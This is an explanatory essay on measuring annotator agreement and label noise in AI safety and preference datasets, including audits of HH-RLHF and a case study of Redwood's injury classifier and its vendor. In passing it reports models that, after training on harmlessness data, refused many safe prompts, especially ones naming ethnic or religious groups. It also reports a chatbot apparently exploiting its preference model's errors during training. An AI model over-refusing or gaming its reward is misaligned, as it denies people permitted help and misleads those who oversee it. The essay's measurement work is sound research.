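Suppose two annotators label 100 answers. They agree that 90 are safe and 2 are unsafe, and they split on the other 8, with each annotator marking 4 of those unsafe. Raw agreement is 92%. Each annotator called 94 answers safe and 6 unsafe, so the expected chance agreement, P_e, is 0.94² + 0.06², or about 0.887, and kappa is only 0.29.

Now suppose both annotators agree that 46 answers are safe and 46 are unsafe, and disagree on 8 as before. Raw agreement is still 92%, but P_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.84.

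The kappa of 0.29 reflects a real problem, since each annotator marked six answers unsafe but they agreed on only two of them. Most of the 92% agreement comes from answers that were plainly safe. But if one annotator had changed a single label, kappa could have been as low as 0.13 or as high as 0.42.

Annotators can agree on most labels and still have a low alpha when few of the labels are positive. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, each labeled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They agreed on 87% of labels about climate security and 88% of labels about fiscal policy, but alpha was 0.43 for climate security and 0.73 for fiscal policy. Climate security was one of four topics on which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive.

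Annotators can agree on more safety labels and still have a lower kappa. For *CourtGuard* (2026), a system that checks model answers against a written policy, three people labeled answers to several kinds of attack. On prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules, they were unanimous on 92% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.53. On prompts that end in a string of characters optimized by a program, they were unanimous on only 80%, but kappa was higher, at 0.73. If all three people labeled every answer, these figures imply that the rarer label made up about 6% of labels in the first set and 41% in the second.

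The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, that keeps the formula for kappa but changes the chance term. With Q categories, and π_q as the average share of labels in category q,

P_e = Σ_q π_q(1 − π_q) / (Q − 1)

With two categories, this is 2π(1 − π), which is 0.5 when the labels are evenly split and approaches zero as one label becomes rare. The reasoning is that someone who calls 94 of 100 answers safe is mostly recognizing safe answers, not guessing. In the first example, P_e falls from 0.887 to 0.113, and AC1 is 0.91. In the second, AC1 is 0.84, the same as kappa. AC2, a related version, counts near misses on a rating scale as partial agreement.

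*LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, used the agreement statistic AC1 because skewed data can produce a low kappa despite high agreement. But AC1 can be high even when the annotators do poor work. If two annotators each flagged six of 100 answers at random, they would agree on about 89 answers, giving a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.87.

Both coefficients change with the share of unsafe answers, even when the annotators' error rates on safe and unsafe answers stay the same. Suppose two annotators each catch 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones, and make their mistakes independently.

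| Share of answers that are unsafe | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 93% | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 40% | 85% | 0.66 | 0.73 |

In Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023), three annotators rated the safety of each answer to about 2,000 adversarial prompts on a five-point scale. Gwet's coefficient ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 depending on the batch, and was higher for models that broke the safety rules less often. The table shows that this pattern can appear without any change in how well annotators judge, though they might also find safer models easier to judge.

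Another alternative, Randolph's kappa, sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) prefers it for imbalanced labels and reports a value of 0.87, compared with 0.72 for Fleiss' kappa. But with two categories, Randolph's kappa is raw agreement on a different scale, so it doesn't account for how rare harm is.

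No single coefficient solves this, but a team can avoid most of the confusion by publishing the counts behind the coefficient and how often annotators agree on the rare label. In the first example, the two annotators used "unsafe" 12 times in total, and 4 of those labels matched, which gives 33% agreement on that label.

### Published figures for safety data

Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of 1,000 red-teaming attacks, half against the largest prompted model and half against the largest RLHF model, and compared these ratings with the attackers' own. On the five-point scale, Fleiss' kappa for the four raters was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as success and lower ratings as failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating.

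Some of the first increase comes from the formula, since Fleiss' kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as being as far apart as ratings of 0 and 4. Krippendorff's alpha with squared differences would have treated 3 and 4 as closer. The attackers knew what they had been trying to get, while the reviewers saw only the transcript.

Researchers usually report agreement on preference labels as a raw percentage. If annotators pick each of two answers equally often, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and workers then gives a kappa of 0.26, the 73% among InstructGPT's screened labelers gives 0.45, and the 77% among its unscreened labelers gives 0.55. These conversions are rough, but they make it easier to compare studies with different numbers of options. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*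 (2023), researchers on OpenAI's early summarization project agreed with each other about 60% of the time when choosing among four texts. Chance agreement among four options is 25%, so kappa is 0.47, about the same as for 73% agreement on a choice between two.

The 63% may also understate how well the workers did. Bai and colleagues suspected that the 320 comparisons behind it were a poor sample, because their preference model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. Better replies were also harder to tell apart, so the accuracy of a later preference model fell from 74% on replies from their first models to 67% on replies from their most recent ones. As models improve, human agreement may well fall for the same reason.

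Some teams publish correlations between annotators' ratings, which don't measure agreement. *AnswerCarefully* (2025), a Japanese safety dataset, reports correlations of 0.56 to 0.70 between pairs of its three annotators. If one annotator rated every answer exactly one point higher than another, their ratings would correlate perfectly even though they never agreed.

AFRIGUARD reports scores at the other extreme. In each African language, three native speakers labeled nearly 2,000 prompts. For languages with lower agreement, the researchers told annotators that it was low and asked them to review their labels, without saying which were in dispute. After this review, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.985 for the safe or unsafe label and 0.977 for the choice among ten categories. The paper's appendix on agreement gives no scores from before the review.

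The first task was probably easy, because a language model had written half the prompts to be safe and half to be unsafe. The category scores are harder to explain. All three Wolof annotators chose the same category for every prompt, although Azime and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt can fit several. Three people working independently would hardly ever agree on every prompt.

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) and *SalamahBench* (2026) fall between these extremes. The researchers behind *Paved with True Intents* chose borderline prompts that an existing safety classifier had got wrong. Two people labeled 500 of the prompts in *SalamahBench*, a safety test for Arabic models.

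| Project | What people judged | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Whether an attack succeeded | Fleiss' kappa | 0.32 (five points), 0.49 (yes or no), 0.55 (without the attacker) |
| Bai and colleagues | Which reply was better, workers against researchers | Raw agreement | About 63% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Which answer was better | Raw agreement | 73% (screened), 77% (unscreened) |
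| *BeaverTails* | Whether a response was harmless, annotators against researchers | Raw agreement | 60–70% at first, 88–92% two months later |
| *Llama 2* | Helpfulness | Gwet's AC2 | 0.37–0.55 |
| *Llama 2* | Safety of answers | Gwet's AC1/AC2 | 0.70–0.95, average 0.92 for Llama 2-Chat |
| *AnswerCarefully* | Safety of answers | Correlation | 0.56–0.70 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | Harm in borderline prompts | Kappa | 0.55 |
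| *CourtGuard* | Whether answers broke a policy | Fleiss' kappa | 0.48–1.00, average 0.79 |
| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | Harm in a prompt and its answer, two people and a model | Fleiss' kappa | 0.72 |
| *SalamahBench* | Harm in prompts | Cohen's kappa | 0.82 |
| Azime and colleagues | Harm in prompts, after a review | Cohen's kappa | 0.985 |

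Ranking these projects by their agreement scores would mean very little. They used different formulas, and some deliberately chose hard cases while others used prompts written to be clear.

### Agreement and correctness

Two annotators can agree and both be wrong. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to clean a drain with a mixture of bleach and vinegar, which gives off chlorine gas. If neither annotator knows this, both will mark the answer safe, and their matching labels will count as agreement.

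When two annotators give different answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree on 92% of items, their average error rate is at least 4%. The agreement rate doesn't show how much higher the error rate is, because they could both be wrong on any number of the items they agree on.

Estimating accuracy from agreement requires further assumptions. If both annotators are right equally often and make their mistakes independently, 92% agreement means that each is right about 96% of the time. Agreement of 73% would mean 84% accuracy, and 63% would mean about 76%. If the annotators share mistakes, their true accuracy is lower.

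Retraining annotators can raise their agreement while lowering their accuracy. If the eight answers on which the two annotators split are all about drug doses, and a team tells both annotators to treat medical answers as safe, raw agreement rises to 100% and kappa to 1. But if five of those answers were dangerous, each annotator now has five wrong, up from an average of four. The team also loses the disagreement that would have led someone to look at those answers.

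A review like AFRIGUARD's carries a milder version of this risk. An annotator who hears that agreement is low may read more carefully, which would improve the labels, or he may change his answers to match what he thinks the others chose. Both responses would raise the final agreement score.

Clearer instructions can legitimately improve agreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one of their tasks with better definitions and guidance for mixed cases, alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. But they also warn against forcing every unclear text into one category, which may raise agreement but reduce validity, meaning how well the labels measure what the researchers care about. For example, labeling any answer that contains the word "bomb" as unsafe would produce almost perfect agreement, but it would also flag history lessons about the Second World War.

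Annotators can agree and still label the wrong thing. Many safety datasets label prompts, though developers often want to know whether the model's answer did harm. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* compared the two on 1,050 pairs of prompts and answers. Labels for the prompt alone matched a model judge's labels for the whole exchange on 63% of pairs (kappa 0.27), and matched those of the two human annotators on 57% to 61%. Better agreement about the prompts would not have removed this mismatch, because a model can refuse a harmful request.

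A team needs more than a second annotator from the same pool to check correctness. For example, it could have a chemist judge a sample of the answers about chemicals, or test whether the links in a reply work.

### How much agreement is enough

Many papers interpret kappa with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff recommends a stricter standard for alpha, relying on data only when alpha is above 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80.

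These cutoffs work poorly on safety data. The hypothetical annotators who catch 80% of unsafe answers would have "fair" agreement on a dataset where 2% of answers are unsafe and "substantial" agreement where 40% are. On the first dataset their AC1 is 0.95, which passes any common threshold, even though more than half of the answers each of them flags are safe.

The confidence interval for a kappa score can also span two levels of agreement. *SalamahBench* reports a kappa of 0.82 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.88, so 500 prompts labeled twice were not enough to distinguish "substantial" from "almost perfect" agreement. Its final label, which combines harmfulness with a category, had lower raw agreement than harmfulness alone (91.0% against 94.4%) but a higher kappa (0.888 against 0.820), because annotators are less likely to agree by chance when there are more options. The paper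 warns against comparing the two kappas directly.

A more useful standard starts from what the team wants to do with the labels.

Red-teaming can work with low agreement between annotators. If one reader in four spots a dangerous answer, the team can look at that answer and decide whether it is a failure. Having reviewers who catch different problems matters more than having reviewers who agree.

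Moderate agreement can be enough for training data. *Paved with True Intents* replaced a dataset's original labels with labels from its own annotators, which had a kappa of 0.55. The average F1 score of classifiers trained on them (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) rose slightly, from 0.800 with the original labels to 0.811. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) found that, for summarization, a reward model trained on comparisons with a range of agreement levels gave better results than the usual preference for high agreement would suggest.

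When two models are compared, the same people should judge both, because annotators differ in how readily they call something harmful. The two people who labeled the 1,050 pairs marked 161 and 103 of them harmful, or 15% and 10%. If a team had used the first person for its old model and the second for its new one, the measured rate of harm could have fallen by about a third even if the models behaved the same.

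Measuring how often a model does harm is the most demanding use of annotators' labels when harm is rare, because a few false alarms per hundred answers can outnumber the real cases. A team needs to know how often annotators wrongly flag safe answers, which agreement doesn't show. A second and third person should check every flagged answer, and some of the unflagged ones to see what the annotators missed.

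Other researchers will treat a benchmark's labels as correct, so somebody should settle disagreements between annotators. The *SalamahBench* team did this for the 45 prompts on which its two annotators gave different final labels. Labeling the whole dataset twice would have taken 21,508 judgments, so more than 10,000 prompts had no second annotator. If the rate of disagreement were the same for those prompts, a second annotator would dispute roughly 900 of their labels.

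Several labels per item can also make up for low agreement between individuals. A standard formula from psychology, Spearman–Brown, estimates the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability r of one:

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Ganguli and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.55 among their reviewers. At that level, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.79 for the average of three reviewers' yes-or-no ratings and 0.88 for six. A team with this level of agreement can therefore still produce fairly stable scores if it can afford the extra labels. The formula counts anything the reviewers share as signal, including a mistake they all make, and adding more reviewers of the same kind won't remove that mistake.

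## Label error and real disagreement

Extra labels help with some disagreements and not with others, because annotators give different labels for different reasons.

Some differences between annotators' labels are random errors. For example, an annotator who has been reading for three hours clicks the wrong button and marks instructions for tracking an ex-girlfriend's phone as safe. Another annotator, or the same one when less tired, would probably have labeled them correctly.

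In a shared error, most annotators make the same mistake. For example, they might mark advice to mix bleach and vinegar as safe because they don't know that the mixture releases chlorine gas.

Annotators can also disagree over values. A 17-year-old asks how to keep her strict parents from finding out about her boyfriend, and the chatbot helps her. Two annotators read the answer carefully and know the same facts. One marks it harmful because it helps a child deceive her parents, and the other marks it harmless because she is old enough to date.

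A researcher can separate these cases with a small follow-up study. If annotators label the same items again a month later without seeing their old labels, most random errors will disappear, while the labels for the bleach and boyfriend items will mostly stay the same. The researcher can then tell the annotators what a chemist says about the mixture. This will change their minds about the bleach item, but no fact will settle the disagreement about the boyfriend item. Asking annotators for their reasons also helps, because someone who misclicked won't have a reason for the label.

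Unclear rules make it harder to tell label error from real disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues compared labels from three trained coders, 165 crowdworkers and 13 language models on the same political science texts, and found that the texts that divided the coders also tended to divide the crowdworkers and the models. Random errors would have been spread more evenly, so the disagreement probably came from the texts or the rules. A clearer rule about what the project calls harmful would also make annotators label the boyfriend answer the same way, but it wouldn't change their opinions of it.

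Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, looked for the causes of unreliable labels in HH-RLHF, the public dataset of comparisons from Bai and colleagues' project. Among comparisons on which annotators often disagreed, 37% involved different thresholds, where people noticed the same fault but only some of them minded it much. Another 29% involved different criteria, such as whether a direct answer is better than a follow-up question, and 28% involved subjective questions with too little context, which leaves about 6% for all other causes. Plain mistakes are more common than this suggests, because the group excludes comparisons where everyone agrees that the original worker chose wrongly. In one such case, a user asked for date ideas other than board games, and the worker preferred a reply about board games.

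### What voting repairs

If three annotators make independent errors and each is right 80% of the time, their majority label is right about 90% of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, which gives a total of 0.896. With five such annotators, the majority label is right about 94% of the time.

If all three annotators misread the rule in the same way, majority voting doesn't correct the error. Most projects probably have a mixture of random and shared errors. Suppose all annotators get the same 10% of items wrong and make independent errors on the rest, so that each is right 80% of the time overall. A majority vote of three is then right 87% of the time, and adding more annotators can't raise that above 90%.

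Anything that influences all the annotators can lead them to make the same error. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, the model's suggestions shifted even the majority choice of five people, because all five had seen the same suggestions.

A vote on the boyfriend answer measures how many people in the pool hold each opinion. It doesn't correct anyone, and a different pool could give a different result.

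### Rare failures

Voting also leaves too many false flags when failures are very rare. If 100,000 answers include three real failures and annotators wrongly flag 1% of safe answers, using one annotator per answer produces about 1,000 false flags. With three independent annotators, the chance that at least two wrongly flag a given safe answer is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003, so about 30 false flags remain after the vote. Even if the vote catches all three real failures, the measured failure rate is about 11 times the true rate.

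Requiring all three annotators to agree would remove nearly all the false flags. But if each annotator catches 80% of real failures, all three will catch a given failure only 51% of the time. A majority of five would leave about one false flag but require 500,000 labels. Labeling everything once and sending only the flagged answers to two more people takes about 2,000 extra labels instead of 200,000, but nobody rechecks the failures that the first annotator misses.

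These calculations assume that annotators make errors independently. If most annotators misread one safe answer in 1,000, such as a surgeon's account of an operation in a dataset about violence, about 100 false flags will remain however many annotators vote.

Label disagreements matter in Redwood's test set of 100,033 snippets because they far outnumber the classifier's misses. Two people labeled each snippet, and a more trusted auditor settled disagreements. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the two labelers disagreed on 391 snippets, or 0.39%. The final labels included 2,447 injuries, and each version of the classifier missed two or three of them.

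If all 391 disagreements came from false alarms on harmless snippets, each labeler's false-alarm rate would be about 0.2%. If the auditor was also no better than the labelers, about one harmless snippet would have ended up labeled as an injury. The classifiers accepted about three-quarters of harmless snippets, so they would probably have accepted that one, and it would have counted as a miss. There were only two or three misses in total, so one false miss would be a third to a half of them.

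Now suppose the disagreements all came from labelers overlooking real injuries. Each labeler would have missed 8% or 9% of the injuries, and about 50 would have been labeled harmless. The classifiers would have caught some of these, but they were trained on labels from the same workforce, so they may well have missed the same faint injuries. The true number of misses could then be several times higher than two. The truth is probably between these extremes, but we can't tell where from the labels alone.

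The researchers also read the four different snippets that the four classifiers missed between them, and considered only one clearly injurious, a remark revealing that a character named Alex had died. In another, someone tells a man that he "didn't look so good" the last time they met, which could mean that he was hurt or drunk. The first classifier missed the death and the final one caught it. If only clear injuries counted, the first classifier would therefore have one miss and the final one none, instead of two each.

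### How much noise a preference model can take

The damage from random errors in preference labels grows faster than the error rate. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, and each label has a probability f of flipping by accident. The share of labels for A is then 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3f, which is 62% at f = 20% and 54% at f = 40%. The margin over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2f, so the number of labels needed to measure it equally well grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2f)². That means nearly three times as many labels at f = 20% and 25 times as many at f = 40%, while at f = 50% the labels contain no information.

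*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that when less than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model slightly when 45% of labels were wrong, but made it worse at 50%.

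Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, flipped labels at random and trained small preference models on the altered data. For two of their datasets, the table gives the share of comparisons in which the model scored the better reply higher. Skywork-Reward contains 80,000 comparisons that its makers filtered for quality, and RewardBench is a separate test of preference models.

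| Labels flipped | Trained and tested on HH-RLHF | Trained on Skywork-Reward, tested on RewardBench | Labels needed to make up for the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 84% | 1× |
| 20% | 66% | 69% | 2.8× |
| 40% | 60% | 61% | 25× |

At 20% label noise, accuracy fell 15 points for models trained on the carefully filtered data, but fewer than two for those trained on HH-RLHF. Accuracy on HH-RLHF had less room to fall, since a model trained on its original labels was already wrong about a third of the time. Some of those measured errors also come from noise in the test labels.

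Label errors also make the chatbot worse. Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, trained a preference model on the altered data and used that model for reinforcement learning. The resulting chatbot won 48.7% of its comparisons, while one trained with the original labels won 74.3%. A separate model scored the first chatbot's answers during training, and the scores fell toward the end, apparently because the chatbot was learning to exploit the preference model's mistakes.

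Researchers have also designed training methods to tolerate wrong labels, with mixed results. Many of these methods modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), ordinary DPO got worse quickly as the share of flipped labels rose, and three modified versions held up better. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same three ideas on preference models, all three were less accurate on average than the ordinary method at 40% noise. Their own technique, in which two preference models choose training data for each other, averaged 68% accuracy, against 63% for the ordinary method. All these methods would correct random flips more easily than a mistake most annotators share, because a shared mistake is a consistent pattern that a model can learn.

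### Audits of Anthropic's harmlessness data

Estimates of how many HH-RLHF labels are wrong depend heavily on who or what does the checking. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran an automated tool that looks for suspicious labels. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels from both people and models. Nobody relabeled the flagged items, so these percentages aren't error rates. The tool also flagged 48% of another dataset, which would be almost worthless if that many of its labels were wrong. The tool probably flags labels that are hard to predict as well as labels that are wrong.

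In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a model disagreed with. A chatbot trained on the reversed labels improved more than one trained on the originals, so the reversals probably corrected more labels than they spoiled. But that comparison depends on who judged the chatbots' answers, and a judge with the same preferences as the model that chose the reversals would favor the chatbot trained on them.

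Zhang and colleagues give examples of comparisons on which their preference models did badly. In one, a user asks how to steal a neighbor's jewelry. The preferred reply recommends breaking a window and disarming the alarm, while the rejected reply declines to give advice. Workers on the harmlessness task were supposed to pick the more harmful reply, so a worker who picked the better one by mistake would produce this kind of label. A worker who was rewarding helpfulness would also produce it.

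Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read a random 4,200 of the 42,000 replies that the harmlessness data lists as preferred. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. In 44.5%, the reply was harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing a string of symbols. The remaining 43.7% were harmful. One researcher read each reply once, so some of these judgments are probably debatable, but small corrections wouldn't change the overall result.

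Most of these labels need not be errors. The workers had to choose between two replies, and if both were harmful, the less harmful one became the preferred reply. Yeh and colleagues point out that without a "both are bad" option, workers may choose more or less at random in such cases. Three careful votes would not have helped, because workers had no way to record that both replies were harmful.

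Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three older models with little or no safety training on the data. Models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons refused at most 1.4% of unsafe prompts, while models trained on the full dataset refused 44% to 63%. But refusals of safe prompts also rose, from about 0.1% to between 16% and 34%. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of one model's answers, up from 0.1%, often in statements that it didn't understand the question, which it had apparently learned by imitating the failed replies.

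The same model also refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data, because workers were trying to provoke prejudice. Removing every comparison whose prompt mentioned one of 50 such identity terms cut the model's refusals of safe prompts from 34% to 23%, but it also cut refusals of unsafe prompts from 61% to 49%. Even if every label were correct, the dataset would still teach a model to treat the names of these groups as signs of harm.

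### The case for keeping disagreement

Zhang and colleagues got better chatbots by training preference models only on the half of HH-RLHF that was easiest to learn. For harmlessness, the chatbot won 64% of its comparisons, compared with 40% when the preference model was trained on the full data. But their method selects labels that fit the general pattern, so it can discard a minority's honest opinions along with labeling mistakes.

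Three labels per item are also too few to show what kind of disagreement a team has. Three annotators will divide two to one 75% of the time if opinion is evenly split, and 27% of the time if 90% of people agree. With 60 labels, the two cases are easy to tell apart, because the larger side would usually have fewer than 40 votes in the first and around 54 in the second.

DICES (2023), a dataset by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues at Google, has enough labels per conversation to look for real disagreement among raters. People held deliberately provocative conversations with a chatbot, and large groups of raters then judged whether its replies were safe. One part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India. In the other part, 123 American raters judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers recorded the raters' backgrounds and found that judgments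 of safety differed by region, ethnicity, age and gender. A single majority label would have hidden these differences. But they are differences between group averages, so they don't show that any particular rater was careful.

PRISM (2024), by Kirk and colleagues, collected preferences from the people having the conversations. Yeh and colleagues cite it as an attempt to make feedback more representative, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Participants described themselves and their values in a survey, then talked with several of 21 language models and rated the replies. Across about 8,000 conversations, which models ranked highest depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted. Participants chose their own topics, so a difference in ratings between two countries may reflect what people asked about as well as what they liked.

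*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines why annotators disagree in datasets that keep every annotator's choice. It sorts the reasons into four groups: vague requests, differences in style, disagreements over refusals, and annotation errors. Most of the disagreements it studied weren't errors. It also found that ordinary preference models confidently picked a winner whether annotators all agreed or were split. This matters for safety because people disagree about whether a model should refuse some requests.

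### Choosing what the model does

The objection to all this is that a chatbot still has to respond somehow when the 17-year-old asks about her boyfriend. It can help her, refuse, or talk to her about why she feels she has to hide him, but it can't answer with a distribution of opinions. Researchers have several ways to choose its response.

Taking the majority label is simple and works well when most disagreement is random error. When annotators disagree over values, the larger group in the pool decides the label, and researchers often know little about that group.

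Weighting makes a divided vote count for less. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate each annotator's reliability with a version of Dawid and Skene's method that allows ties, and drop comparisons whose likeliest label is a tie. They then multiply each remaining comparison's effect on training by

½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

where s is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split, after weighting by reliability, and λ controls how sharply the weights differ. With five equally reliable annotators and λ = 0.5, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.98, a 4–1 vote 0.75 and a 3–2 vote 0.53. The weight can't fall below one half, so a nearly even split still has a considerable effect.

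Huang and colleagues report better results than standard methods, but their method assumes that each comparison has one true preference, even though they say they don't mean to impose a single correct answer. An annotator who consistently holds a minority opinion will look unreliable, so her vote will count for less on every item, including those where she knows more than the others.

Training separate models, or separate preference models, for different groups avoids forcing everyone into one answer. This suits matters of taste, such as how long or formal an answer should be. But it needs a lot of data from each group, and PRISM's 1,500 participants average only 20 per country. It also works badly when the harm falls on someone other than the user. A man who wants to track his ex-girlfriend would choose the model that helps him, and her preferences would have no effect on it.

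When researchers state a rule, they openly decide what the model should do. They can use disagreement to find where they need rules. Nakamura and colleagues suggest sending people the texts on which several language models disagree, then using what they learn to improve the guidelines. A rule doesn't make the annotators who disagree with it wrong, but putting it in writing lets them object to it.

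A team can use different methods for different items, such as voting on clear cases and writing rules for contested ones, as long as it has kept each annotator's label. HH-RLHF records only which reply was chosen, so nobody can tell from the dataset which comparisons people would have disagreed on.

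## Buying labor from a vendor

Buying labor through a vendor saves a small team a lot of effort, but it also gives the vendor control over details that can change the results. For example, a labeling vendor may deliver only the majority answer for each item, which would prevent the team from studying disagreement among annotators.

### Three arrangements

A team can buy labor through an open platform such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific, a managed vendor such as Surge AI or Scale, or an expert broker such as Mercor. Brokers find doctors, lawyers, programmers and other professionals and place them on a client's project.

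| | Open platform | Managed vendor | Expert broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recruits | The platform signs people up, and researchers set filters | The vendor | The broker, by credentials and interview |
| Who trains | Researchers, mostly through the task page | The vendor's managers, using the researchers' guidelines | The client, the broker's team leads or both |
| Who pays the workers | Researchers, through the platform | The vendor | The broker |
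| Who sees the workers | Researchers see an ID and can send messages | The vendor, and researchers if the contract allows it | The broker, and often the client |
| Who holds the data | Researchers, though the platform may keep a copy | Often the vendor first, then the researchers | Whoever runs the software, which may be either side |

These are typical arrangements, and a contract can change any of them. Teams that hire freelancers directly, for example through Upwork, train the workers and check all the work themselves.

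A vendor mainly offers speed. To hire 40 trained annotators by next month on its own, a team of five would have to advertise, test several hundred candidates and arrange payment, possibly in several countries. A vendor already has annotators and a way to pay them, and usually does a first check for careless work.

A team that hires through a vendor gives up direct contact with the workers, so it may never hear that a rule confuses them. It also knows less about who they are and how long they stay, and the vendor decides how to explain the team's instructions to them.

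Expert brokers can have the same problem, even though their workers are highly qualified. Bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed a communications specialist whom a broker had placed on a project for a leading AI lab. She said that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task while the workforce tripled, and that team leads rarely answered questions about bugs or changes to the guidelines. This is one anonymous worker's account, but such changes would seriously affect a project's data. When a workforce triples, two-thirds of the workers are new, and in this case everyone also had less time per task. If the share of answers marked harmful fell that month, researchers who hadn't heard about the changes might conclude that the model had improved.

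### What the vendor's fee buys

Public prices are rarely much help because the cost depends on the task and the people doing it. MLCommons, an independent organization that publishes AI benchmarks, scored companies partly on cost when choosing suppliers for a safety benchmark, but its paper on the benchmark, *AILuminate* (2025), gives no prices.

A team can estimate whether a vendor is worth the money. Suppose it needs three labels on each of 10,000 answers, at two minutes per label, for a total of 1,000 hours of work. At hypothetical rates of $20 an hour for workers it pays directly and $35 an hour for a vendor, the labels would cost $20,000 or $35,000. If a researcher's time costs the team $100 an hour, the vendor must save 150 researcher hours to cover the $15,000 difference, or finish enough sooner to justify it.

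Recruiting, testing and paying 40 people could easily take that long the first time. It would take much less on a second project with the same workers, so the case for a vendor weakens as a team builds its own pool. Either way, the researchers will spend time writing guidelines and auditing labels.

The largest avoidable cost is usually doing the work twice. If the vendor misunderstands a rule and every label has to be replaced, the team pays another $35,000. A pilot with 200 answers takes 20 hours of labeling and costs $700 at the same rate, so it is worth running even if it has only a small chance of catching such a mistake.

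### What Surge AI supplied to Redwood

In its account of Redwood's injury project, Surge AI says it assembled a team of labelers with suitable skills, trained them on Redwood's instructions and had them attack the classifier. Another version of Surge AI's account also advertises quality controls and real-time communication. Redwood got people who could write inventive fiction without having to find them itself.

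Surge AI's account is an advertisement, and one of its numbers is hard to reconcile with the research paper. The company wrote that it had returned "tens of thousands of examples" to Redwood. Ziegler and colleagues list fewer than 10,000 attacks that people wrote or rewrote. This total covers all their contractors and includes attacks set aside for testing. GPT-3 produced another 14,000 or so by paraphrasing. Surge AI may have been counting ordinary snippets that its workers labeled, or attacks that Redwood later discarded. The other version of the account gives the figure as "thousands and thousands", which fits the paper better.

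Surge AI also described the task as finding text that is "violent" toward a living person or animal. Under Redwood's definition, a character who catches pneumonia would count although nobody has been violent. The looser word wasn't only the vendor's, since Redwood's own rewriting page told contractors to keep the snippet "violent". Redwood's document on edge cases probably limited the confusion. Surge AI recalled a lively debate among its staff about whether a zombie counts as a living person, which is a question the client should hear about and settle. (Zombies didn't qualify.)

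Redwood kept some of the work outside the vendor's control. It ran the rewriting tool on its own website, and both Surge AI and a separate group of contractors labeled the tool-assisted rewrites. But Surge AI's labelers judged snippets in Surge AI's interface instead of the one Redwood had built.

### The missing "unsure" answer

Redwood's final tests lacked an "unsure" option. A misunderstanding with the vendor, which Ziegler and colleagues don't explain, left the option out of the labeling for the main test set. The researchers then removed it from the tests with adversarial examples for consistency.

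The change made labeling in the tests different from labeling in training. In training, Redwood had counted "unsure" as an injury because it wanted a cautious classifier. In the tests, labelers had to mark each doubtful snippet as either an injury or harmless, so some that would have counted as injuries in training presumably counted as harmless.

The adversarial examples give a rough indication of how much this could matter. By the end of training data collection, labelers were answering "yes" to 70% of the contractors' rewrites and "unsure" to 20%, so without "unsure" the share of "yes" answers could have been anywhere from 70% to 90%. It was 84% in the test set. If nothing else had changed, that would mean labelers called about 14 of every 20 doubtful snippets injuries, but other things did change, including a stricter threshold for the attacks.

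Counting doubtful attacks as successes makes a classifier look easier to break than it is. Suppose a contractor submits ten attacks in 200 minutes, and seven are clear successes, two are doubtful and one is harmless. Counting only the clear ones gives 29 minutes per success, and including the doubtful ones gives 22. The final classifier seemed to attract more doubtful attacks than the first, so counting them as successes may have hidden some of the improvement from training. But contractors might have written clearer attacks if they had known that doubtful ones wouldn't count.

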